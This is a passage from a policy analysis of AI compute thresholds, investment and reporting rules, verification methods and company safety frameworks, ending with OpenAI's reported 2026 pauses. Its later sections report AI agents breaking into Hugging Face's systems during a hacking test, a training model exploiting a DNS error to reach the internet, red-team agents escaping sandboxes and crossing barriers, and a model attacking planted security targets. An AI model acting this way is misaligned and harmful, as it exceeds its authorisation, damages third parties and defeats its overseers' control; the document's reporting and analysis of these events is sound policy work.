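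These rules were meant to restrict what Chinese developers could buy, so their effect on Nvidia's designs is evidence of how a seller behaves near a limit. The rules did not reduce Chinese developers' desire for more powerful models, and may have encouraged them to look for other suppliers.

### Notice and prohibition for investors

The US Treasury uses training compute to decide which Chinese AI companies Americans may finance. Since 2 January 2025, American investors have had to find out how much compute such a company used, or intends to use, to train its model.

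| Training compute | Rule for a US investor |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{23}$ operations | No duty based on compute |
| Above $10^{23}$, up to $10^{25}$ | Notify the Treasury |
| Above $10^{25}$ | Do not invest |

The prohibition starts at $10^{24}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Some uses, including military ones, trigger a duty to notify or a ban at any level of compute. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt. An investor who breaks the rules can face a fine of twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury can force a sale.

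Investors may send the notice up to 30 days after a deal closes. The Treasury therefore learns where American money is going, but it normally has no chance to stop a deal that requires only notice before it closes, as the FTC does with a reported merger. On its own, the notice requirement is a weak deterrent because it adds little more than paperwork.

The notice band could deter more investment because there is a prohibition above it. A venture fund usually holds its investments for years and expects to put more money into those that succeed. At the usual growth in training compute, a company at $10^{24}$ operations could pass $10^{25}$ within two years, and the fund could then be barred from investing again. A cautious fund might therefore not invest at all. The lower threshold would then deter investment by giving early warning of a ban, even if the Treasury never read the notices.

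It is hard to establish whether this has happened. The Treasury keeps individual notices confidential, and American investment in China had fallen sharply before the rule existed. PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, put US venture capital investment in China at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022. President Biden did not order the new controls until August 2023. Investors may have anticipated them, since Congress had been debating similar proposals, but they were also reacting to China's crackdown on its own technology companies and a worldwide fall in venture capital. Low investment since 2025 would therefore be expected even without the thresholds.

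Investment rules may also matter little to a company with its own money. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known Chinese model of that period, was in the notice band when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. But DeepSeek had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its work, so there was no American investor to deter.

In 2025, Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders that sold an AI agent. The Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under the new rules. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it did not, partly because Manus built its product on models that other companies had trained. If that reading is correct, a compute threshold for investors leaves out companies that add valuable abilities to another company's model.

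Congress wrote the investment controls into law in December 2025 and extended them to more technologies and countries. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

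## Reporting thresholds for AI training compute

The Treasury uses training compute to restrict investors. Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it to impose duties on developers. The order's duties were legally binding until President Trump revoked it. The other duties are also binding, though New York's don't begin until January 2027. None of the four rules bans training a model above its threshold.

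### What each rule requires

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a model that would use more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$. Companies had to describe planned training as well as current training, so officials could in principle learn of a run before it began. They also had to report their security measures, their safety test results, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

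Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The cluster threshold was $10^{20}$ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size, running flat out, would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}.$$

Cluster reports would therefore have shown officials who could cross the model threshold quickly, even if a developer kept quiet about its plans.

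The reporting section of the order names no penalty. Its legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that makes wilful refusal to supply required information a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the department had not finished the rule.

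The European threshold is ten times lower, at $10^{25}$ operations. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the developer far more than reporting.

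A developer usually knows before a large run begins that it will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main run. If developers then have two weeks to send the notice, the Commission should receive it at the latest between a week before the run starts and a week after. That is early enough for somebody to object before the model is finished. But the notice would contain little about risks, since nobody can test the model yet. Erben and colleagues would prefer a first notice three to four weeks before training and fuller ones later.

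California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, again sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer that releases a model above the threshold to publish a report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

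The law does not require anyone to report how much compute a model used, or to tell the state that a training run has passed $10^{26}$ operations. Compute determines which developers have duties under the law, and the first report on a particular model may come only at release. If a company keeps the model for its own use, it publishes no release report, though a large developer must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Officials who wanted to discourage a particular training run would often learn of it too late.

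The RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Large developers must also register with the state, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Since the definition covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above $10^{26}$ operations, a company that registers is in effect admitting that it has done so at least once, but it does not have to register again for later models above the threshold.

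Accounts of the New York penalties differ. The governor's announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a cap of $1 million per violation.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives reports | First notice of a new model | Highest penalty |
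|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023–2025) | $10^{26}$ | Commerce Department | When the company plans it | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the older Act |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | European Commission | Around the start of training | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | The public and a state emergency office | Usually at release | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | $10^{26}$ | The public and a state financial regulator | Usually at release | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

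The American fines are small compared with the cost of the projects they apply to. At half its peak speed, an H100 would need about 56 million hours to do $10^{26}$ operations. At $2 an hour, that is about $110 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 1% of the cost of chip time alone. A European fine could be much larger, at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. But companies incur all of these fines for failing to report or to meet the other duties, not for the training itself.

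### Whether anyone stayed below the line

No developer appears to have said publicly that it shrank a model to avoid one of these thresholds, and several have trained models well above them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch AI's estimates to count about 30 publicly available models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as of April 2025, including two trained with more than $10^{26}$. Epoch's own count that June was a little over 30 models above $10^{25}$.

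The two largest were probably Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, but xAI probably crossed the American threshold while the order was still in force. Musk had said in early January that Grok 3's main training run was complete, and Epoch's estimate for that model is several times $10^{26}$. Planning and building for a run of that size also takes many months, so neither company could have waited for the reporting duty to end before starting work.

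The European count is weaker evidence because all 30 or so models predated August 2025, when the duty to notify began. Still, developers had known about the threshold since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and they kept crossing it. They may even have had a small incentive to release models sooner, because models already on the market by August 2025 received two extra years to comply. The superpowers had a similar but much stronger incentive to hurry before their limit on nuclear tests took effect in 1976.

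There is some indirect evidence from 2026. Infobae and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. If they are right, both companies have trained or begun training a model above $10^{26}$ operations, and so have crossed California's threshold too. But neither article gives a compute figure, and a company may have crossed the threshold before California's law existed.

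The evidence so far shows that these rules have not stopped frontier developers as a group. They may still have had some effect, since a smaller company could have scaled down a model or dropped a plan without telling anyone.

A forecast that does not account for deterrence could help reveal such a loss. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world would use for AI and assumed that developers would split it between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. From this, they estimated how many models would exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028.

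| | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above $10^{26}$ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast may be too high if regulation makes large models less attractive to release. But a count below the forecast would not reliably show deterrence, because the forecast's interval is too wide. If the median forecast were exactly right and the rules then deterred a third of the models above $10^{25}$, the count would be 110, still inside the interval. Chip shortages or a fall in investment could produce the same number. The European rules also do not cover models offered only outside the EU, so a developer could avoid them without training a smaller model.

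### Why the estimates cannot reveal bunching

In merger data, an excess of deals just below the notification threshold showed that companies were adjusting to it. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for AI models. A rough count would be inconclusive, mainly because outsiders do not know a model's training compute accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below the reporting threshold.

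Suppose that 90% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, and that errors in either direction are equally likely. A developer that deliberately stopped at $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the European threshold, would have about a 44% chance of appearing above it. If ten developers all stopped there, probably only one or two of the estimates would fall between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$, where an analyst would look for them. The rest would be scattered so widely that the bunching would be almost invisible.

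Better measurements would help, but there are also too few models to establish a reliable pattern. Wollmann could compare thousands of mergers from before and after Congress changed the threshold, but as of April 2025 there were only about 28 public models between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations. One developer could change the pattern by releasing three sizes of the same model.

Training compute has also become harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that among the companies making reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute. Analysts can sometimes infer a figure from a model's performance or its developer's chips, but these inferences are least reliable for the models that matter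 most.

Even the large drop in the number of models at $10^{26}$ is not a sign of restraint. In April 2025, about fourteen models fell between the two thresholds for each one above the higher threshold, because the largest models had only just reached that level of compute after companies had built up to it for years. On the median forecasts, the two groups would be about equal by the end of 2028.

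Developers also change the size of their models for reasons unrelated to law. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was released about six months later. OpenAI was getting large improvements from extra training after the main run, and could apply that training to a smaller model more cheaply and quickly. At the time, Californian legislators were debating SB 53, which would make $10^{26}$ operations a legal threshold. Even if GPT-5 turned out to have used slightly less than that, the engineering reasons would be a more convincing explanation than the pending law.

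### What more efficient training does to a fixed threshold

Efficiency gains make even genuine restraint hard to interpret. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continues, an ability that needs $C_0$ operations today will need

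$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

after $t$ months. An ability that takes $10^{25}$ operations would take about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ three years later. With the slower rate in the range it would take $1.7 \times 10^{24}$, and with the faster one about $7 \times 10^{22}$.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what perfect deterrence would achieve. If every developer stopped at $10^{25}$ operations, they would need about 27 months of efficiency gains to match what $10^{26}$ operations can do today. That delay could be valuable, but it would be temporary. It might be longer in practice, because researchers find some efficiency improvements by experimenting at large scale and would find fewer of them under such a limit. It might be shorter if companies moved money from bigger runs into efficiency research.

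California's legislators partly anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### The dispute over raising the European threshold

More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, but most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations because the current one covers many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute is most useful for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator can then examine closely. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the earlier defence of thresholds as filters, so the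 two papers are not fully independent.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that tens of models would probably cross the existing one within months. The European Commission had not committed to a change, but by May its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

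The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A regulator that wants to see new abilities early should raise it as the frontier advances, so that staff spend their time on the newest models, while one that wants to track every model above a fixed level of danger should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues set out both aims and choose the first, largely because the second could cover more models than the Commission has staff to assess. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, as they point out, but this safeguard works only if somebody notices the model.

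The strongest critics of compute thresholds would replace them with tests of what models can do. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian safety bill in 2024, he questioned whether a model's size and cost should determine who is regulated. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that regulators would then have to test every model, which small companies could not afford, whereas a compute threshold limits testing to a handful of rich companies. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. By then, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. The Trump administration sided with the critics in its voluntary order of June 2026, which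 selects models through classified tests of their hacking ability. Such tests measure the danger more directly than compute does, but they take place only after training.

One compromise is a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning expect this to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, which would suit a regulator with limited staff. Its flaw as a deterrent is that the developer of the largest model could never escape the rule by training a smaller one. If that developer halved its run and still had the largest, the threshold would halve too. Smaller developers could leave the rule's scope by waiting for the leader to train a larger model.

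Raising the European threshold would at least allow a before-and-after comparison like the one Congress created for mergers in 2001. If the old duty had deterred developers, models trained with between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations should become more common relative to larger ones after the change. Small numbers and poor estimates would still be a problem, but the comparison would be more informative than another count under the same threshold.

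Experts are divided on whether compute thresholds should exist. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
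| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A developer that crosses a compute threshold should assess risks further | 0.97 |
| It should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| It should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues disagreed most over whether some thresholds should use training compute. They also disagreed over using compute to pick out models for closer examination. Respondents outside the private sector mostly supported this use, with an average of 0.79, while those in the private sector averaged −0.17. The private-sector average may come from only about a dozen people, since all five private-sector averages reported for the survey's largest differences are multiples of one-twelfth.

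The survey found moderate support for notice and further testing once a developer crosses a compute threshold, and little confidence in compute as a measure of danger. If regulators share that view, a developer that crosses a threshold should expect questions rather than punishment. The survey had no question about whether a threshold would slow developers down.

### Who could check a report

Developers can avoid triggering reporting thresholds, so a missing report does not prove that no large model exists. When developers do report, they count their own compute. Outsiders could check that count in several ways, but the most thorough methods are the furthest from ready.

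The cheapest check is to make a developer calculate the total twice. One method is the multiplication of chips, speed and time described earlier, adjusted for the share of the chips' capacity in use. The other starts from the model. For an ordinary language model with $P$ parameters that learns from $D$ tokens, or pieces of text, the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

Meta published enough about the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Meta also reported 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, with 38% to 43% of their capacity in use, which gives between $4.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{25}$. The results differ by 10% to 25%, and both are well above the European threshold. A comparison this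 close could catch a developer that understated its compute tenfold in only one of the two calculations. It would not resolve a dispute about a model near the threshold, or catch a developer that carefully falsified both sets of figures to match.

Erben and colleagues recommend this double calculation. They also recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But a developer that had found a better way to train would look the same as one that had under-reported, and with compute requirements halving every eight months, such models should appear regularly. An unusual result could therefore justify asking the developer questions, but not fining it.

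Employees are another source of information, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows how long a training run lasted may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Transformer considers secret training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it to the government with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for hiding an entire frontier run, which hundreds of employees and suppliers would know about, but less persuasive for underreporting the amount of compute used. A company slightly over the threshold could leave out some preliminary or failed runs and argue that it had interpreted the rule correctly.

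Companies that rent out chips could confirm some of the figures from their billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as possible today, and cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has shown that this works against customers who try to disguise their training. The software would also raise many false alarms if training jobs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Rental records also don't cover training in a developer's own data centre, and they show too little about a developer that spreads its work among several providers.

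Electricity meters can show that a large data centre is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running climate simulations or other heavy computing. No published study reports how often an inspector relying on them would be wrong. The meters are better suited to finding undeclared sites, which an inspector could then visit if the law allowed it.

The most direct check would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software can interfere with them. One proposal would put as many as 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of its transistors, and stop the chip once it had performed its permitted number of operations. No working prototype existed when the paper appeared in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to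 four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips would have the feature. Even then, a counter would show only how many operations a chip had performed, and an inspector would still need to know which of them went into which model.

For now, regulators rely mostly on documents. The AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's records and evaluate its model, which are stronger powers to check than the American states have under their reporting laws. The Act also requires it to publish and update a list of the models that pose systemic risk, which would let rivals and researchers compare the notices with what they know of each company's data centres. In May 2026 the Commission's page on these duties gave an email address for notices but no list of notified models, though one may exist elsewhere on its site. California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal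 risks out of its public records and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. From the start of 2027, a similar law in Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits of whether developers comply.

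## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Under the new American state laws, much of the standard for auditing an AI developer is a document the developer wrote. This document, called a safety framework, is the company's published policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. In it, the company names an ability that would be dangerous, describes how it will test for it, and promises to respond if a model turns out to have it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as advance commitments to take safety measures once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

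A company that reaches its own threshold can stop or slow training, withhold the finished model, or release the model but restrict who may use its most dangerous abilities. Of these, only stopping or slowing training prevents or delays the capability itself, and companies have rarely done that because of a threshold.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical capability levels for several kinds of danger, including hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

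A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development because it could do serious damage from inside the company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra against this definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Human experts then tested it against a hardened web browser and operating system. It took control of a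 computer that had only opened a web page, and it gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

Even with results this strong, somebody has to decide whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems, because the definition contains no number. When companies cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they usually treat it as if it had. This is cautious, but the company still judges when the doubt is serious enough.

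The tests also come late, because developers can only test a model that already exists. Astra already had the abilities that worried OpenAI when the company first concluded that the model might be at the Critical level. A capability threshold can therefore affect the next training run, the release or the list of customers, but it can prevent an ability from arising only if the developer predicts it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to address this by asking developers to estimate when they might pass their highest level of risk.

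### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House about testing, security and openness. This was the first large set of promises to a government, and it included no capability thresholds and no promise to stop development. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

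In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had kept their eight commitments. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence.

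| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Protection of model weights was the weakest area by far. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the other five earned about half the available points.

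A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. The companies had committed to public reporting on only one of the eight subjects. They also had reason to stay silent about security, since details could help thieves. The wording of the July 2023 promises also left large gaps, because they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, they did not apply to any model from a signatory that never overtook GPT-4.

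A high score does not show that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 by attacking it before the model's release in March 2023, four months before the company promised the White House that it would do that kind of testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they would have done the same without it.

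### The Seoul promise not to develop

Companies went much further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The wording is as strict as a ban, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and the text names no one who could overrule it.

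The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral. Some of the eight may have had no model near a dangerous level, but all had promised a framework, and publishing one is much easier than pausing development. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

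Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. The passages they quote cover testing models and fixing problems, but not stopping development. A framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released in July 2025 is closer to the Seoul commitments. Its yellow lines call for extra precautions, and its red lines can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The two organizations offered it as an example for other developers, who are free to ignore it.

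### What companies did when they reached a line

Published frameworks and scores cannot show what a company will do when keeping a promise goes against its interests. The events of 2025 and 2026 are more informative, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

| Date | Line or trigger | What the company did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 has crossed its weapons threshold | Released it with stricter security and filters | Access |
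| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Released it with extra safeguards | Access |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking | Released it with extra safeguards | Access |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's own promise to pause | Removed the promise | The line itself |
| July–August 2026 | Incident: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks | Development |
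| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in hacking | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Part of development |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | Released it, with advanced hacking abilities for testers only | Release date and access |
| 20 September 2026 | Incident: a model in training reaches the internet | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Development |
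| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra does not meet OpenAI's safety standards | Shelved the release planned for October | Release |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical | Released it to vetted customers | Access |

The three models that reached lower thresholds in 2025 and early 2026 all went on sale. The two companies that developed them added filters, monitoring and security, and neither announced that it had slowed training. Both did what their frameworks committed them to do at those levels. The result was safer development without deterrence, the outcome described at the beginning.

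OpenAI's Astra model is the strongest case for the opposite view, because the company paused some of its work after reaching a threshold it had set in writing beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, called this the first time an AI company had publicly announced slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability.

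### Separating the threshold from the attack

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 cannot all be attributed to the threshold, because the company was also responding to an attack by its own AI agents. In July, a group of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

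The best-known pause seems to have been a response to the attack. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI links this pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to harden its training systems. Immediately after the attack, it also stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

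The threshold also led to other restrictions. On 7 August OpenAI began requiring automatic monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only in reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also applied its strictest isolation rules to work on Astra because of the suspected Critical rating. Eleven days later, a significant number of research jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new rules.

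OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it tightened security and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. This delay is harder to attribute to a single cause, because both the attack and Astra's abilities made those steps seem urgent. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The threshold itself therefore probably had a real but limited effect. It determined which model got the strictest treatment and gave OpenAI a rule to apply within a day of reaching its conclusion, but it did not stop all work on Astra. OpenAI was also already rebuilding its security after the attack when the test results arrived, which may have made it more willing to pause than it would otherwise have been.

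OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a considerable amount, but a developer would probably not give up a leading model to save it.

### From a warning level to a product category

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company began rolling the model out two days later, 27 days after saying it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

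The restrictions mainly limited access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards on the general version might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme for people defending computer systems. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters served as a backup for requests the model did not refuse.

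The evidence on the model's own behaviour was better. OpenAI planted tempting targets in the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Those results give OpenAI a reasonable case for release, but the company built and ran the tests, decided what result was good enough, and had a valuable product to release.

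In November OpenAI released a second model at the same level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had built GPT-6 Cyber specifically to find and exploit software flaws. The article said a few vetted customers had been offered the model, and all approved members of OpenAI's programme for advanced security work would get access within weeks. OpenAI said the model had helped produce working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The company had sent details of hundreds of the flaws, with proposed repairs, to the kernel's maintainers.

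In August, a Critical rating was grounds for pausing work on a model, but by November OpenAI was deliberately building a product that would receive one. The framework had always allowed a Critical model to go ahead with adequate safeguards, and finding flaws before criminals do is a real benefit. But the rating may even attract security firms that want the most capable tool available, and a threshold that mainly determines who can buy a model gives its developer little reason not to build the next one.

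### The September pause and the shelved release

The next pause came after a research model in training exploited an error in the system that translates website names into network addresses and gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The pause was unrelated to any capability threshold.

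The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company ended that pause on 1 October, after cutting its research systems off from the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from those systems, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. It also said it had found no easy route out that its monitors would have missed. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training.

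OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had matched the pause and relied on public statements would have held back for 22 days longer than OpenAI did. That time, twice the length of the pause itself, would count towards the delay in detection in the condition for restraint between two rivals. A company could easily reduce this problem by announcing a restart on the day it happens.

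The same autumn, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the model's October release because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than its level of capability, so OpenAI might have released an equally capable model that reliably stayed within its authorisation. The decision is still good evidence that an internal standard can block a planned release.

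Incidents caused the broader interruptions to training in 2026, while the Critical threshold caused a narrower one. After an attack on another company, OpenAI and everyone else knew that OpenAI's controls had failed. A test result only suggests what might go wrong, and a company can respond by adding a safeguard. An incident also creates pressure from victims, regulators and the press, which a threshold alone does not. A company might well have paused after either incident even without a framework.

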